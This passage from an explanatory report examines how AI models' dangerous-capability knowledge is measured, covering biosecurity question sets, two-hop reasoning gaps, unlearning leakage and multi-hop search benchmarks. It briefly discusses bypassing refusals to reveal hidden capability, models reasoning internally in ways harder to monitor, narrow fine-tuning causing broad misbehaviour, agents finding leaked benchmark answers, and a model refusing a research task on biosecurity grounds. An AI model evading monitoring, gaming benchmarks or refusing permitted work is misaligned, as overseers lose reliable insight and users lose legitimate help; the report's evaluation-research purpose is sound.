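Two related tests from SecureBio had similar results. The thirteen models scored between 43.2 and 59.3 percent on 200 questions about molecular biology, and between 48.3 and 61 percent on 100 questions about laboratory work with human pathogens. SecureBio says that 33 percent on the first test and 31 percent on the second would beat the median expert, and every model scored higher than that. Testers can therefore no longer use either test to show that one of these models knows less than a specialist, even though no model is close to the maximum score on either.

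### What follows from a low or a high score

Li and colleagues state the usual interpretation of these tests. A model that scores low on WMDP "likely" lacks the knowledge it would need to help with malicious use, but one that scores high is not necessarily unsafe, because it may lack "the reasoning ability to combine the knowledge" into the necessary steps. Epoch AI takes much the same view of benchmarks in general, treating poor results as a good sign and good results as highly ambiguous.

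Treating a low score as reassuring depends on several premises. The first is that the questions represent the knowledge that matters. The 122 withheld questions support this for WMDP's biology section, but only on average. A model can score badly overall and still know the few facts that a particular person is missing.

A model can also score low for reasons other than not knowing the answers. In Reflection AI's virology results, refusals count as wrong answers, as do responses that run out of space before reaching a conclusion. Formatting can also affect scores. Reflection AI's instructions used a dollar sign as a placeholder in the required answer format, and some models copied it into their replies. The marking software would have treated those answers as missing if Reflection AI hadn't removed the sign first. Someone who gets past a model's refusals or fixes its formatting may therefore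 find it more capable than its score suggested.

The most doubtful premise is that the model will continue to lack the knowledge it lacked during the test. If its weights are public, someone can train it further. Li and colleagues removed cybersecurity knowledge from a small model and found that further training on general computing text restored its performance. Letting the model look things up is much easier. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which had never learned much of the relevant biology, did well when given the passage containing the answer.

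A hypothetical calculation shows how much depends on this last premise. Suppose that 100 of 200 models could give someone serious help and 100 could not. On a knowledge test, 95 of the first group score high, as do 60 of the second, which know the facts but can't combine them. Of the 45 low scorers, only 5 could give serious help, or 11 percent. Of the 155 high scorers, 95 could, or 61 percent. Since the starting figure was 50 percent, a low score is strong evidence that a model can't give serious help, while a high score is weak evidence that it can, which matches the usual interpretation. Now suppose that every model gets a search tool, and that 20 of the 40 harmless low scorers can combine facts once they have looked them up. Then 25 of the 45 low scorers, or 56 percent, could give serious help, and a low score is no longer reassuring.

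O'Brien and colleagues counter that if a search tool can find the information, a person could search for it without the model, so the model probably provides little uplift. That works for single facts, but a search engine doesn't join the documents it finds, so a model that can join them may still provide substantial uplift. Inferring low risk from a low score therefore seems safe only when the model has no access to the missing information, or when the person could combine the information just as well alone.

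A high score is harder to interpret. Shortcuts and leaked answers can inflate it, and the model may still be unable to combine the facts it knows. A high score on WMDP's biology questions is weak evidence of practical ability because the questions are simple and guessable. Epoch AI gives more weight to scores above expert level on the Virology Capabilities Test, because that test is very difficult and focuses closely on practical problems, but remains sceptical about inferring uplift from multiple-choice questions.

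Ambiguous results can still justify precautions. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached its threshold for significant help with weapons. Epoch AI thinks this was largely justified, although it also thinks existing tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop weapons. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) takes a similar position on biological and chemical risks. The lab could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in its "yellow zone", which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and it says any further claim would need a more detailed assessment.

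### The case for keeping question sets

Question sets are cheaper to run and easier to repeat than more realistic tests. Good questions are expensive to write, but once they exist, a tester can give a set such as WMDP to a new model without hiring a biologist, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. Marking is automatic, so two testers who use the same version, prompts and settings should get much the same result. Testers can therefore compare a model before and after a safeguard is applied, as Li and colleagues did with unlearning.

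Public questions also allow comparisons between companies' models. Epoch AI notes that outsiders rarely learn how one developer's model performs on another developer's private test. When the details of a private test are also secret, outsiders have to trust the developer's interpretation. Anyone can read WMDP's questions, which is how researchers found that so many were guessable. Comparing scores still requires care, because different versions have different questions and some evaluators leave out the images.

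Thousands of short questions can also sample many more areas of knowledge than a detailed test of a few routes to a weapon, though they examine each area less thoroughly. Li and colleagues point out that the detailed test can miss all the other routes, so a low score on it doesn't prove that a model is safe. A question set also carries a smaller information hazard than a realistic account of an attack, because it can avoid the most dangerous material and never has to assemble a complete plan.

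Li and colleagues also defend testing knowledge against the objection that the real obstacles are materials and equipment. They argue that those obstacles may shrink as laboratory automation and outsourcing improve, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around them. This argument supports measuring knowledge as one part of the risk, but it doesn't support treating knowledge scores as a measure of the whole risk.

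These strengths make question sets suitable as a cheap first screen. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plan to start with open benchmarks such as LAB-Bench and WMDP, then move on to harder questions with expert comparisons and, more ambitiously, to safe laboratory experiments in which people work with and without a model. This can save a great deal of money if weak models stop at the first stage. But if the first stage is closed-book and users will have a search tool, it could also screen out a model that knows few of the facts but is very good at combining them.

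## How models join facts they have learned

To answer the question about blueberries in the chalk village closed-book, a model has to recall that the soil there is alkaline (the bridge), then recall what alkaline soil does to the bush. A model that knows both facts may still get this wrong, particularly if it has to answer without writing anything down first.

### Two lookups in one pass

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, from bottom to top, and the top layer produces the next word. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) explain that a model can fail to combine two facts if its layers store them in the wrong order. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" without writing any intermediate steps, a model has to find John Lennon and then Yoko Ono in a single pass through the layers. If it stores the first fact in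 the 20th layer and the second in the 10th, it finds Lennon too late to look up his wife. Writing down "John Lennon" first avoids this problem, because the name becomes part of the text that enters at the bottom layer and the model can do the second lookup in a new pass.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model looked up both facts. One question used by Yang, Kassner and colleagues asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" only because her name and the country often appear together in its training text. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, they therefore exclude questions whose starting point and answer may have appeared together in training.

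Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for the bridge, or intermediate answer, inside a small Llama 3 model by translating the contents of its middle layers into words. When the model correctly gave the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite usually appeared in those layers, but when it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name did not. The model may have learned to go straight from film to year, or it may have stored the name in a form their method couldn't read. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also treats it as an open question whether models split such questions into steps.

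### Defining the compositionality gap

Two-hop questions are older than chatbots. In *oLMpics*, a set of reasoning tests for early language models, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) included questions such as "When did the band where Junior Cony played first form?" The term "compositionality gap" comes from Press and colleagues (2022), who asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopaedic subjects. They found that the models consistently failed to combine some facts that they could recall separately. The gap is a conditional probability:

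$$\text{gap} = P(\text{combined answer wrong} \mid \text{both parts right})$$

For example, a model might be asked 1,000 two-hop questions and the 2,000 single-fact questions that make them up. It gets both single facts right for 600 of the two-hop questions. Of those 600, it answers 420 correctly when it has to combine the facts and fails on 180, so the gap is 180/600, or 30 percent. The calculation excludes the other 400 questions because the model was missing at least one of the facts, and its failures there may be due to ignorance.

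Some papers divide the same 180 failures by all 1,000 questions, which gives the joint share, 18 percent. Khandelwal and Pavlick define the gap this way in their text, although their main chart shows the conditional share. The joint share can be misleading because it shrinks when a model has learned fewer facts, which can make the model seem good at combining them.

Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, divide by the number of wrong combined answers instead. If the model in the example also gets 60 of the other 400 questions right through luck or memory, it has 520 wrong answers, and 180 is 35 percent of that. They report up to 18 percent on this measure, for Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Their test also supplies the documents, so the figure doesn't measure closed-book recall. The study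 is about combining documents in different languages, but the 18 percent comes from Chinese questions with Chinese documents. When at least one document was in another language, the highest average was 11 percent.

### How large the gap is in recent models

Khandelwal and Pavlick tested 18 kinds of two-step task. A Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters failed to combine the steps in 20 to 100 percent of the cases where it could do each step, depending on the task. On four of the tasks, this failure rate fell from 72 percent in the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, to 39 percent in the largest, with 405 billion. In OLMo 2, another open family, it fell from 74 percent with 1 billion parameters to 49 percent with 32 billion. But the gains shrank as the models grew, and the largest Llama model did no better than the one with 70 billion parameters.

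Only two of those four tasks concern facts about the world. One requires going from a park to its country's capital, and the other from a book to its author's birth year. The remaining two involve arithmetic and translating a word's opposite. The standard prompts didn't name the task, so the model had to infer it from ten examples. Some of the failures may have occurred because the model misidentified the task.

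*ImplicitHop*, by Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), tests remembered facts in newer models more directly. They built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. They turned off the models' written reasoning and used a chain only if the model knew every fact in it. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered 37 to 64 percent of the two-fact questions, a gap of 36 to 63 percent.

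None of these models answered more than 12 percent of questions with four or more hops correctly. A four-hop question needs three joins. If the best two-hop model succeeded at each join independently 64 percent of the time, it would answer 26 percent of four-hop questions correctly, so longer chains are harder than the two-hop figure suggests.

The same models got every two-hop question right when the prompt contained the facts, even with invented names and sixteen decoy chains mixed in. They therefore seem to have trouble mainly with using remembered facts. Still, having the facts in the prompt doesn't always help this much. When Detkov and colleagues gave the models a list of links in a random network, the models named a point exactly two links away only 9 to 40 percent of the time. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models with 8 billion parameters trained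 from scratch on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The prompt gave three people's birth years, then said that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. Guessing would score 33 percent on the two-hop question that followed, and the best models scored about 50.

*ImplicitHop* tests only open models, so its results don't show how well the leading closed models perform without written reasoning. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and found a gap of 49 percent, but OpenAI has since released much more capable models.

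### Facts that never appeared together

Questions about real people and films can't show whether a model has already seen the combined fact, so Balesni and colleagues invented the facts. They fine-tuned several models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, which means they trained them further on a smaller set of text. They taught the models in one example that Russ is married to Hay, and in a separate example that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training also included the combined questions and answers for 450 of the 693 invented couples, to teach the models how to combine such facts.

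For the remaining couples, the models recalled each fact almost perfectly, but when they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance at identifying where someone's spouse was born. When Balesni and colleagues put both facts in the same training document, or in the prompt, Llama 3 8B could sometimes combine them without writing out its steps.

The model could also sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught it an invented person's favourite programming language, then asked who created that language. It answered about 20 percent of such questions correctly without writing out steps. It knew only about 65 percent of the real facts, so its success rate when it knew both parts was perhaps 30 percent. They conclude that experiments can mislead in both directions, because a model may succeed on real facts by having memorised the combination,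 or fail on invented ones because it learned them in an artificial way.

For *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, so the models learned the facts in pretraining rather than fine-tuning. Each person had attributes such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. For some people, the training text also contained sentences that linked two people's facts. The others appeared only in plain biographies.

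One model correctly answered 97 percent of single-fact questions about the second group, but only about 1 percent of two-hop questions. No mixture of training text raised two-hop accuracy for this group above 2 percent. For people who had appeared in linking sentences, the best mixtures produced two-hop accuracy of 76 to 78 percent, but three-hop accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 percent.

Even the 76 percent may not reflect much joining of facts. Linking sentences that named the friend did not help when used alone. The sentences that did help gave the friend's attributes without naming the friend, which comes close to stating the combined fact. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the training created associations for particular people rather than a general ability to combine facts. They also caution that their models were small, and that they don't know whether related facts in ordinary long documents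 could have the same effect as their linking sentences.

If these results hold for large models, immediate recall is probably a poor way to find the kind of link Swanson found between two sets of papers, even if the model knows both sets well. Its training data would probably contain few texts that join them.

### Why knowing both facts is not enough

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model on a large set of invented facts written in symbols, along with two-hop questions built from some of them. With enough training, the model could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had served as the second step of a question in training, even when the first fact had only appeared alone. When the second fact had only appeared alone, its accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

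They trace this to the different roles of the lower and upper layers. When a model learns that Hay was born in Showing, the lower layers look up the birthplace, and the upper layers only turn the result into a word. When someone asks where Russ's spouse was born, the lower layers are used to identify the spouse, Hay. The upper layers then have to look up Hay's birthplace, which they have never learned to do for this fact.

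Zhang and colleagues tested the explanation by training the upper layers to do such lookups, and the model did substantially better on the questions it had been failing. In another version, they sent the text through the same layers twice, so that the layers that had found the first fact could also find the second. That model succeeded on every type of two-hop question. The weakness may therefore depend on how developers build and train their models, and a test result from one design may not hold for another.

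In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on changed facts, such as a person's new citizenship. The models almost always stated the new fact correctly. But when a question required the new fact as an intermediate step, such as naming the head of state of the person's country, they were right only about 30 percent of the time. With the facts they originally knew, they were right just over half the time on the same multi-step questions.

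According to Shi, fine-tuning trains the model to output "Japan" but doesn't change how it represents the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" when it uses that phrase to reach another fact. In most cases, the phrase's representation in the middle layers was still closer to the old country's than to the new one's. When Shi replaced it with the representation of the new country, one model's accuracy rose from between 21 and 28 percent to about 55 percent. Shi also devised a training method that makes the two representations match from the start. Models trained this way combined new facts more often than their original ones.

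Both accounts may be right, because they concern different failures. In Shi's questions, the model already knew and could use the second fact, and the obstacle was the newly taught first fact. The second fact was the obstacle in Zhang and colleagues' hardest questions. Neither study shows which problem matters more in a large model that learned both facts during ordinary training, as is usual in dangerous-capability evaluations.

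### What written reasoning changes

Letting a model write out its steps often closes much of the gap. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment with invented couples, accuracy went from chance to high. Khandelwal and Pavlick compared models that reason in writing before they answer with ordinary models of the same generation:

| Developer | Ordinary model | Gap | Reasoning model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
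| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 49% | o4-mini | 18% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | DeepSeek-R1 | 31% |

Out of 100 questions where the model could do both parts, GPT-4o would combine them correctly in 51 and o4-mini in 82. But these are different models, and OpenAI does not publish enough about either to show how much of the difference comes from the written reasoning. The researchers also limited the reasoning to 2,000 tokens. A cleaner comparison would give one model the same questions with and without written reasoning.

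Meng and colleagues did vary the instructions to a single model. Telling it to think step by step only partly fixed the cases where it had answered both parts correctly but failed to combine them. Giving it the right sub-questions in order worked much better, raising its average score for overlap with the correct answer from about 7 to 40 percent. The model could often answer a question once somebody had broken it down. That matters for uplift, because an expert may know which sub-questions to ask, while a novice depends on the model to come up with them.

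A test's result can therefore depend on whether the model is allowed to reason in writing. WMDP's standard scoring doesn't allow it, which probably has little effect on scores for questions that need one fact. A composed task scored this way would mostly measure whether the model can do several lookups in one pass, and a model that scored low might still solve the task with a few lines of written reasoning. Testers who want to know how much a model could help someone should let it reason in writing, since the person using it will also let it do so.

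Forbidding reasoning is instead useful for testing whether a model must put its thinking into words. Balesni and colleagues wanted to know this because developers hope to catch harmful plans by reading what models write. Monitoring is more likely to catch complicated plans if models have to write out the steps. A model that could do all the steps internally would be harder to monitor, even if its scores with reasoning were unchanged.

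The argument that single-fact scores overstate risk because models can't combine what they know is weaker when models reason in writing. The large gaps that support it mostly come from tests without written reasoning, which is not how people usually use a model for a difficult task. Even with reasoning, o4-mini failed on 18 percent of questions that needed only two steps, so the argument still has some support.

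### Inferring what no document states

In two-hop questions, the training text states each fact outright. Models can also infer a fact that the text only implies. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces this research to Berglund and colleagues (2023), who fine-tuned a model on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that speaks German. When someone addressed the model as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the prompt did not mention the language. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the model uses information from its training that is absent from the prompt.

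Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on examples that each gave some information about a hidden concept, but not enough to identify it on its own. The models worked out the concept and used it in tasks unlike those in training. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) calls this inductive out-of-context reasoning, in which a model infers a common pattern from many observations in its training data.

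Suppose that no document in a model's training data says that a particular village has alkaline soil. One gardener there complains that her blueberries have turned yellow, another says his lavender is thriving, and a third resident complains that her kettle is full of limescale. Each remark could have another explanation, but alkaline soil over chalk would fit all three. A model trained on enough of these remarks might come to treat the village as chalky without having read that it is.

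A model can do this and still be unable to combine two plainly stated facts about Russ and Hay. One plausible reason is that the model joins information at different times in the two cases. If a single hidden fact helps the model predict hundreds of training examples, training pushes it towards that fact. Working out where Russ's spouse was born does not help the model predict the separate statements about Russ and Hay, so it has to make that connection later, when someone asks.

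Later studies have found models generalising in this way about their own behaviour. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews several by Betley and colleagues. Models fine-tuned on insecure code could describe the code they write as insecure. Training a model to give 19th-century bird names made it act as if it were living in that century in other contexts too. In related experiments, narrow training on insecure code or risky financial advice made models behave badly in many unrelated areas. These results show that a model can learn more from its training text than any one example states, although a general tendency is very different from a precise technical fact.

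This is a problem for developers who try to make models safer by filtering dangerous documents out of the training data. A filter that checks documents one at a time will remove those that state a hazardous fact but may leave many that contain clues to it. The experiments don't show how often a model would reconstruct a technical fact from such clues, since the researchers supplied examples that all pointed to the same hidden concept. Ordinary text contains fewer clues about most facts and much more irrelevant material. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models also scored at chance when the answer options were hidden, which suggests that the remaining training data was not enough for them to recover most of the missing knowledge.

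### Why deleting a fact may not be enough

Unlearning has a similar weakness, because a model that has lost a fact may still know others that imply it. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Harry Potter novels. A model made to forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can work it out if it still knows that Arthur is the father of both. Wang and colleagues use "superficial unlearning" for removing only the target fact, and "deep unlearning" for also breaking the chains of other facts that lead to it.

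They define success in terms of the model's confidence in each remaining fact. A chain is only as strong as its weakest fact:

$$C(P) = \min_{t \in P} u(t)$$

P is a chain of facts that implies the target, t is one fact in the chain, and u(t) is the model's confidence in that fact after unlearning. Deep unlearning requires the model's confidence in the target and in every such chain to be at or below a chosen threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, and the model is 0.95 confident that Arthur is Ron's father and 0.9 confident that he is Ginny's. Confidence in the chain is the lower of the two, 0.9, so the model can still infer that Ron and Ginny are siblings even if its direct confidence in that fact is zero. Lowering either confidence to 0.3 would break this chain, but the model may know other chains, such as one through the children's mother.

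Their method searches the model for such chains, checks that each one implies the target, and then picks a set of facts whose removal breaks all of them at the lowest total penalty. Wang and colleagues report that superficial unlearning left target facts reliably inferable in models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, and that their method produced deeper forgetting while doing less damage than removing every supporting fact. However, any chain the search misses stays intact.

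Other researchers have started to test for this kind of leakage. *GONE* (2026) uses two-hop and three-hop chains to check whether a model can still reach a deleted fact. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) sets two conditions that a direct question about the deleted fact does not test: the fact must stay inaccessible along varied multi-hop paths, and it must not come back when someone applies recovery methods after unlearning.

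The results of these tests also depend on whether the model can reason in writing before it answers. A model that must answer at once may fail to get from Arthur to the siblings only because it is poor at joining remembered facts, which would make its unlearning look deeper than it is. The same model might recover the relation if it could first write two sentences of reasoning.

Deep unlearning is likely to be harder for hazardous science than for facts about the Weasley family, because the facts that imply a dangerous conclusion may be ordinary biology or chemistry that students and doctors need. When Li and colleagues used unlearning on a small model, they damaged its knowledge of ordinary virology, even though they were not trying to remove everything from which the hazardous knowledge could be inferred. A developer who tried to remove all of that would have to decide how much legitimate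 knowledge to lose with it.

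## How models find and join information across documents

A model that has lost the fact that Arthur is Ron's father can look it up if it has a search tool. What it learned in training then matters less than how well it finds, reads and combines what people have written. Detkov and colleagues' models joined remembered facts poorly but answered every two-hop question correctly when the facts were in the prompt. However, those facts were short and clearly stated, while real documents are long, mostly irrelevant and sometimes contradict each other.

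### One question from search to answer

*Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (Krishna, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) introduced FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that each need between 2 and 15 Wikipedia articles to answer. One question concerns Punxsutawney Phil, the Pennsylvania groundhog who supposedly forecasts the end of winter every February. It asks how much earlier Phil would have had to start forecasting to make a forecast in the same state as the US capital.

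An agent that searches for the US capital will find Washington, which isn't in any state, and may conclude that the question makes no sense. It has to work out that the capital used to be somewhere else, then search again. Pasting a whole question like this into a search engine rarely helps. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *BrowseComp-Plus* on hard questions with about six supporting documents each. A standard keyword search returned 1.2 percent of those documents in its first five results. The best method they tried, which compares meanings as well as words, returned 14.5 percent. Agents do better by splitting the question into smaller searches.

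The agent then has to read far enough into the right page. Search tools often return only the beginning of a document to save space. Chen and colleagues showed their agents the first 512 tokens of each result, and this cut the answer out of every document that contained it for 13.5 percent of the questions. When the researchers also let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35 to 44 percent.

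The agent needs to find on the right pages that the capital left Philadelphia in 1800 and that Phil made his first official forecast in 1887. An article about Philadelphia contains many dates, and an agent could easily take 1790, when the city became the capital, instead of 1800.

Linking the pages requires noticing that Philadelphia and Punxsutawney are both in Pennsylvania, which does not appear in the question. Pennsylvania is the bridge between the pages, and one typical failure is to give the bridge as the answer. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) describes an agent for multi-hop questions that guards against this by rejecting a final answer if it is only an intermediate result, already appears in the question, or is the wrong kind of thing, such as a place name in reply to "when".

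Sources may also conflict. Some accounts start Phil's career in 1886, when the local newspaper first reported the custom, and others start it in 1887. The answer is 86 or 87 years, depending on the start date, so the agent has to decide which date the question-writer had in mind. An agent that reads only one account won't know about the conflict.

Agents also have to judge when to stop searching. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the open model Qwen3-32B made fewer than one search per question on average, despite instructions to use the search tool, and got about 10 percent right. GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question and got 70 percent right. Models can judge when to stop more easily if their confidence matches their accuracy, because overconfidence in a wrong answer can end a search too early. The calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy,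 was 55 percent for GPT-4.1 and 9 percent for GPT-5.

The groundhog question now needs only a subtraction. Other FRAMES questions end with a more awkward step, such as converting a year into Roman numerals, and a model that does all the research correctly can still answer incorrectly because it gets that step wrong.

### HotpotQA and MuSiQue

Test designers have found it surprisingly hard to write questions that really require two documents. *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths over Wikipedia Graph for Question Answering* (2019) explains that annotators for HotpotQA, an influential 2018 question set, looked at two related Wikipedia paragraphs and wrote a question about them. In the usual version, a model gets ten paragraphs, only two of which are relevant. About 80 percent of the questions involve a bridge, and the rest ask for a comparison, according to *Single Sequence Prediction over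 Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023).

A bridge question is meant to require facts from two paragraphs. For example, a question might ask for the city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology, when one paragraph names the university and another gives its location. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) reports that graduate students did almost as well on 200 bridge questions when one of the two paragraphs was missing. They scored 82 out of 100 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, compared with 87 when they had all ten paragraphs supplied with each question.

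The researchers then sorted the questions by what a reader had to do to answer them. Only 27 percent needed both paragraphs. In another 35 percent, the irrelevant paragraphs were too weak a distraction, so a reader could skip the first hop. For example, a question might ask for a city when only one paragraph mentions a plausible one. Another 26 percent contained so many clues that part of the question was enough to find the answer, and 8 percent didn't involve two steps. A model that read one paragraph at a time, and so couldn't combine information across paragraphs, scored 67. It still scored 52 after the researchers removed what looked like essential information from the questions.

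A high score on HotpotQA was therefore poor evidence that a model could join information across documents. WMDP's guessable answer options are a similar problem, but in HotpotQA the shortcut was in the documents.

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, tried to block the shortcut by building longer questions from single-hop ones, a method described in *ConRAG* (2026). They took single-hop questions from five existing datasets and joined two when the answer to one was a named person, place or thing mentioned in the other. For example, "Where did Billy Giles die?" and a question about that place's currency become "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" They kept a combined question only if a solver couldn't answer any later part without the answer to the part before it.

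Trivedi and colleagues repeated this to make about 25,000 questions, with chains of up to four hops. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, including irrelevant ones that look relevant. A model limited to one hop scored 30 points lower than on earlier question sets, and the gap between people and models was three times as large. They also made a version with matching unanswerable questions, which penalises models that answer even when the documents don't support an answer.

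MuSiQue is also limited as a guide to risk because its questions are artificial and the test's creators have already found the documents. Researchers still use it to develop new methods, as the two 2026 papers show, but both test sets date from a time when models struggled to connect two paragraphs on the same page.

### Tests that make the model search

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, requires the model to find documents on the live web. Its 1,266 questions cover subjects such as entertainment, science and history, and have short, easily checked answers. A question might describe a person by five obscure characteristics and ask for the name. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the question-writers confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's research agent couldn't answer the questions.

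Models have become much better since then. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 91.5 percent for Astra, 90.8 for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. With 1,266 questions, a score near 91 percent has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so these results don't show which model is best. Steel.dev, which tracks mostly self-reported scores, lists 93.3 percent for a team of agents running on Claude Mythos 5, compared with 88 percent for a single agent.

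Strong results are no longer limited to closed models. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored 91.2 percent according to its developer. AREX-2, also open-weight and with only 27 billion parameters, reportedly scored 84 percent, although it could take up to 1,500 turns on a question. The test set is close to saturation, so it is of little further use for telling strong models apart.

BrowseComp's questions are meant to be difficult for people too, so most people probably couldn't score above 90 percent in a reasonable time. But the benchmark tests models alone, so it doesn't measure uplift.

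Answers can also leak onto the web, where an agent may find them without doing the research. Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 after a better checking process flagged 11 answers found this way in a multi-agent run. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got 8 right, and the overall score fell from 86.8 to 86.6 percent. Any leaks the checks missed would still inflate the score.

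Because the live web changes, two testers can't be sure that their agents searched the same material. Chen and colleagues therefore made BrowseComp-Plus, with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. They asked an OpenAI model to find web pages supporting each BrowseComp answer. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking that the pages supported every clue and together were enough to answer the question. The team kept 830 of the original 1,266 questions. The rest of the collection consists mainly of misleading pages, which the team found by breaking each question into about seven smaller ones and searching for those.

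The best score in 2025 was GPT-5's 70 percent. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) report 94.9 percent for GPT-5.4, but only part of that gain came from the model. They tested it with three different harnesses, the software that runs a model's searches and controls how much text it gets back. With the weakest harness, it scored 84.7 percent. The best harness searched long passages but returned only the few most relevant sentences from each, and let the model request more. A tester with a poor harness could badly underestimate a model, so the harness is part of elicitation.

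Vuong and colleagues also tried two related question sets with far larger document collections. GPT-5.4 got 51.3 percent of 232 questions right when it searched about 6 million Wikipedia articles, and 68.4 percent of 57 questions when it searched 553 million web documents. The second figure has a standard error of about 6 points because there are so few questions. The two sets also have different questions, and Steel.dev lists GPT-5.4 at 82.7 percent on the original BrowseComp, where it searched the live web, which is larger than either collection. The quality of the search tool and the choice of questions therefore probably matter at least as much as the number of documents.

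FRAMES questions are easier to research, since they need only Wikipedia and usually name something to start from. About 71 percent require just two or three articles. Krishna and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading model in 2024. It scored 41 percent from memory and 66 percent when they made it search in several rounds. Newer models would probably do much better.

### Research reports

A person planning a project usually wants an account of the literature, including where it is wrong, rather than a one-word answer. These reports are much harder to grade because there is no answer key and an expert has to read each one.

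Constantinides and Quick (2026) give a small example in *Asking open models about molecular biology*. They asked several models to research how a technique for preparing patient samples works, a subject on which researchers have published little. The models could search for and read papers. Quick, a molecular biologist who wrote the question, graded eight reports from five models at between 60 and 85 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 refused the task on biosecurity grounds.

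All eight reports had high factual accuracy, and most of the models combined findings from different fields to reach a plausible mechanism. The better reports differed from the worse ones in how they handled conflicting information. Many either criticised the technique for missing something that no technique could detect in practice, or repeated a negative claim and cited a study that hadn't tested for it. Both claims are in the literature, so checking the report against its sources would not have caught either mistake. The model needed to check whether the source had any basis for its claim.

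One of the two best reports cost five cents and took less than four minutes. The same model scored 60 percent at a lower effort setting and 85 percent at the highest, so a single run at default settings might have given a poor idea of its ability. But the test used only one question and one grader, and the models could easily rank differently on another question. There is much less evidence on synthesis than on short answers.

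### Separating retrieval failures from joining failures

Rerunning the same questions with the documents supplied lets a tester separate an agent's failures to find documents from its failures to combine them.

Suppose that any question a model fails with the documents supplied would also defeat it if it had to search. The share of its search failures that retrieval doesn't explain is then:

$$\text{joining share} = \frac{1 - A_{\text{documents}}}{1 - A_{\text{search}}}$$

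A is accuracy in each condition. Two of the studies report both figures for the same model, and they point in opposite directions:

| Test and model | Wrong with search | Wrong with documents supplied | Joining share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-4.1 | 56.4% | 6.5% | 12% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-32B | 88.3% | 16.8% | 19% |
| FRAMES, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 27.1% | 80% |

For BrowseComp-Plus, the table uses the runs in which the agents could open whole documents. Most of the failures in those runs came from retrieval. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason in writing before it answers, got 93.5 percent right when Chen and colleagues gave it the supporting pages. They checked the questions it still missed and found that the pages contained what it needed. Fifty of Qwen3-32B's failures occurred because the documents were too long to fit in its input. Without those, its joining share would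 also be about 12 percent.

On FRAMES, giving Gemini 1.5 Pro every article raised its score only from 66 to 73 percent, so finding the articles was a much smaller part of the difficulty. About 80 percent of the remaining errors were on questions that involved arithmetic, reading tables or converting the answer into another form, so many of them may not have been failures to join information. That leaves roughly 5 questions in every 100 that the model failed even though it had the articles and the questions involved none of these steps. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-4.1 failed on 6 or 7 in 100. The two tests' results on joining in the narrow sense may therefore be closer than the table suggests, though Gemini may have failed some of the FRAMES arithmetic questions for reasons other than the arithmetic.

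The formula also understates joining in one respect, because an agent has to join documents while it searches. Someone looking for Phil's capital can't search for Philadelphia until they realise that an earlier capital might be in Pennsylvania. An agent that misses this connection never finds the second page, and the formula counts that as a retrieval failure. Supplying the documents gives the agent the connection as well as the text. Chen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about open models, whose main limitation in the tests was difficulty alternating between reasoning and searching.

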